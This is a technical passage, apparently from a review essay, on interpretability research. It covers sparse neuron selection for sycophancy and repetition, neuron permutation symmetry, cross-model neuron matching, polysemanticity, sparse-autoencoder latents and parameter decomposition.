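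Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, followed L1-selected neurons for sycophancy and repetition (getting stuck in a loop) through fine-tuning. In each of 23 models, they fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the MLP neurons, much as Gao and colleagues had done for hallucinations, and kept the neurons with positive weights. This gave 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. The repetition classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate on held-out data.

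The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer one answer to another. For each version, they found the main directions in which the selected neurons' activations varied, keeping enough directions to explain 90% of the variance. The overlap in the table is the average squared cosine of the angles between these directions and the base model's, so 1 means the two sets span the same space and 0 means they are at right angles. The repetition rate measures repeated three-character sequences.

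| Training | Intended change | Overlap, repetition | Repetition rate | Overlap, sycophancy | Sycophantic preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | More | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| SFT | Less | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| DPO | More | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| DPO | Less | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| SFT, then DPO | More | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SFT, then DPO | Less | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

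Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, whereas DPO mostly keeps the structure and changes how the model uses it. But DPO applied to the base model hardly changed the behaviour. The two DPO versions differed in sycophantic preference by only 0.04, compared with 0.32 for SFT, and the version trained to repeat itself more had a slightly lower repetition rate than the one trained to repeat itself less. Training that changes behaviour less may also change activations less. To tell whether the method or the size of the behavioural change explains the result, the researchers would need SFT and DPO runs that change the behaviour by the same amount.

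The experiment also leaves open whether an L1 penalty would select the same neurons after fine-tuning. All the trained versions together had 26 distinct selected neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy, the same numbers as the base model alone. New fits would almost certainly have added some neurons, since even resampling the data replaces about a third of the hallucination neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have reused the base model's selection for every version.

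The experiment does show that the original neurons remain informative after fine-tuning. The base model's directions scored 70% to 110% as high as a fine-tuned version's own directions at separating the two kinds of answer in that version. A researcher could therefore monitor the same neurons after fine-tuning, but would have to repeat the selection to find any that had become relevant.

### Why indices do not carry over to a separately trained model

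Two models trained from different random starting weights do not share a numbering. A layer with two neurons shows why. Let the layer's input be x, and let neuron j have incoming weight wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ. With activation function φ, the layer computes

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁x + b₁) + v₂φ(w₂x + b₂).

Now swap the two neurons, moving each one's weights and bias with it. The layer computes

v₂φ(w₂x + b₂) + v₁φ(w₁x + b₁),

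which is the same sum in a different order. The output is therefore identical for every x.

For example, let φ(t) = max(0, t), with no biases. Neuron 1 has w₁ = 1 and v₁ = 2, so it responds to positive inputs. Neuron 2 has w₂ = −1 and v₂ = 3, so it responds to negative inputs. The output is 4 for an input of 2 and 3 for an input of −1. Swapping the two neurons leaves these outputs unchanged, but neuron 1 now responds to negative inputs. Testing the layer's inputs and outputs therefore can't reveal which numbering it uses.

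Repeated swaps can produce any order, so a layer with 10,240 neurons, as in Gemma 3 4B, has 10,240! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 36,000 digits. Training favours none of them, because it draws the initial weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution and updates them by the same rule. Reordering the neurons at the start would only reorder them at the end. If a neuron in one model has a single counterpart in the same layer of another, the chance that both have the same index is 1 in 10,240.

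Reordering neurons does not affect a sparse classifier fitted to one model, because the coefficients move with their columns, but it prevents researchers from pooling data across models as they do across people. Suppose neuron 5 correlates with refusal at 0.8 in model A and is unrelated to it in model B. In a table with equal numbers of prompts from both models, and features and labels on the same scale, column 5 correlates with refusal at only 0.4. With ten models, if neuron 5 is unrelated to refusal in nine of them, the correlation falls to 0.08. A Lasso would probably discard the column, even though refusal might depend on a similar neuron in every model.

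Attention heads within a layer have a similar symmetry, but layers do not, because they act in sequence. Depth is therefore the closest equivalent to anatomical position, though it supports only coarse comparisons. For example, Bair and colleagues found that the universal heads in five models were all in the first two layers.

### Restoring a correspondence

One remedy is to reorder one model's neurons to best match the other's. A researcher runs the same prompts through both models, correlates every neuron in a layer of model A with every neuron in a layer of model B, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose neuron A1 correlates with B1 at 0.3 and with B2 at 0.9, while A2 correlates with B1 at 0.8 and with B2 at 0.7. Keeping the original numbering gives a total of 1.0 and swapping gives 1.7, so the researcher pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1.

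A search for a neuron's best match in another model always returns a pairing, even if the models have nothing in common. With 100 independent prompts, the best match among 10,240 unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation of nearly 0.4. A match needs to exceed this chance level and hold up on new prompts before it can stand in for an anatomical landmark.

Matching units between networks can work well in image classifiers. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match those of a separately trained one. They could then average the two sets of weights with essentially no loss in performance, provided the networks were sufficiently wide and trained on a simple image dataset. Single neurons match less often in language models. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens,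 and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. If a sparse selection consists mostly of neurons without such a match, researchers cannot check it neuron by neuron in a second model.

Wang and colleagues instead compared groups of neurons, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the selected neurons in one model and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the same examples. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. They did this for sycophancy in all 23 models, first with raw activations and then with the contribution scores used in the hallucination study. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs.

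| Models compared | Activations | Contribution scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Same family | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| All pairs, random neurons | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For the most strongly correlated sums alone, the correlation averaged 0.94 over all pairs of models using activations and 0.97 using contribution scores, compared with 0.37 and 0.32 for random neurons. This suggests that most models represent sycophancy in a similar way, although the high correlations could also arise because the researchers selected the neurons in every model to predict the same label. If a sum in each model correlates with the label at 0.97, the two sums will correlate at 0.94 even if they have nothing else in common. Computing the correlations separately for sycophantic and truthful answers would show whether the models share more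 than the ability to tell the two apart.

Interventions allow researchers to compare models without matching their components. Wang and colleagues amplified each model's own selected neurons, and repetition increased in every model they tested. Bair and colleagues found five heads in each of six models whose removal greatly reduced mathematical accuracy. These results show that the selection procedure works in several models, but not that the selected components have the same function in each.

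### Whether a neuron is the right unit

An atlas can also be wrong about what counts as one region, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether a neuron counts as one functional unit. Anthropic (2023) argued that it does not, because many neurons are polysemantic, or responsive to apparently unrelated inputs. In one image classifier, a single neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to several combinations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the image classifier AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

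If a concept is spread over many neurons, an L1 penalty makes it harder to find all of them. A direction of length 1 with equal weights on k neurons has weights of 1/√k, so their absolute values sum to √k. The L1 penalty is therefore ten times as large when the concept is read from 100 neurons as when it is read from a single unit aligned with it, while the squared penalty is the same for both. As a result, the Lasso tends to keep only a few of the neurons, which makes the reading less accurate.

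*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original Inception image classifier was easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. The paper also covers the language model Qwen3-32B, counting neuron "poles" rather than neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that takes both positive and negative values has two. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

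These percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might call the neuron polysemantic, while someone who had followed its training would see one job that had expanded.

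A classifier gives each neuron one coefficient, so if positive values mark one concept and negative values another, that coefficient has to cover both. The contribution scores in the hallucination study drop the sign, so strong activations of the positive and negative poles can't be told apart. Giving each pole its own column, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), would let the L1 penalty keep one and discard the other.

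Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the same token, "John", for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

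How a sparse classifier uses this neuron could depend heavily on the label. The neuron may be enough on its own if the label is whether the model answers "John". If the label is whether the prompt concerns the Bible, the classifier also needs other neurons to cancel this one's response to password cracking, and it would select them as suppressors. A neuron can therefore have a clear effect on the output and still be an ambiguous predictor of the input. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron may not be the only one that carries a fact.

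### How many neurons a model uses at once

Neurons with one main function would make a selected set easier to interpret, but not necessarily shorter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that was far more important than the rest, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

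This suggests setting weak activations to zero before fitting a classifier. Otherwise the Lasso may select a neuron because its weak activations correlate with the label, even though the model hardly depends on them. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and weak activations could matter more for a particular behaviour.

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' figure also understates the share for their model, because they left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model needed about 12% of its active neurons.

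These counts cover everything a model needs to predict the next token. A single behaviour may need far fewer, as Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement.

The reply also found that neurons inside experts look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This sorting can mislead a sparse classifier such as the Lasso. If the table contains a zero whenever the router has not chosen a neuron's expert, the Lasso may select the neuron only because its non-zero values indicate the router's choice. Adding that choice as a separate column would help to separate the neuron's own contribution from the router's.

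### Learned units

Sparse-autoencoder latents are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix, but there are far more of them to select from. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, about a hundred times the number of MLP neurons in all of Gemma 3 4B. The compressed-sensing formula k log(N/k) implies that finding five relevant features among 34 million latents would take only about 40% more measurements than finding five among Gemma's neurons, provided the features were nearly uncorrelated.

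A larger problem is feature splitting. As an autoencoder grows, it may replace one latent for dogs with ten for different breeds. A classifier that recognises dogs would then need ten coefficients instead of one, and its L1 penalty would be ten times as large if the activations kept the same scale. It might omit the rarer breeds, so the selected set would depend on which breeds were common in the prompts.

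The latents also change between training runs. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed. With 131,000 latents, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of them. A latent's index identifies it only within one published autoencoder, since another autoencoder for the same model numbers its latents differently and may have no counterpart. If a Lasso selects ten typical latents, only about three will have a match in the second autoencoder. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself.

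Groups of neurons are a compromise. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) breaks MLP activations down into sparse combinations of neurons that are active together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these groups worked better than steering with autoencoder latents. With groups as columns, the L1 penalty would keep or drop whole combinations instead of selecting arbitrarily among neurons that always act together. But some neurons belong to several related groups, so two selected groups may not be separate mechanisms.

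Finding better features does not guarantee better edges between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly separated features interact through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. A search could select such a connection if it ranked edges by weight alone, but not if it measured their effects on real prompts.

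Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ.

Each piece, called a subcomponent, takes the dot product of the input with v꜀ and outputs u꜀ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent more mechanisms than there are neurons.

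Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix copies its input, and the input is always a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). One decomposition has a subcomponent for each coordinate, and every input needs both. Another has a subcomponent for each of the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each input needs only one. Bushnaq and colleagues' method favours the second kind. It minimises the number of subcomponents that matter on each input, and requires the output to be preserved when the others are ablated in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

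They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The subcomponents showed less feature splitting than the latents of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. In attention layers, a subcomponent typically spanned several heads. For a single mechanism, an L1 penalty on heads might therefore select four heads where a penalty on subcomponents would select one subcomponent. It could also fail to distinguish two mechanisms that use the same four heads.
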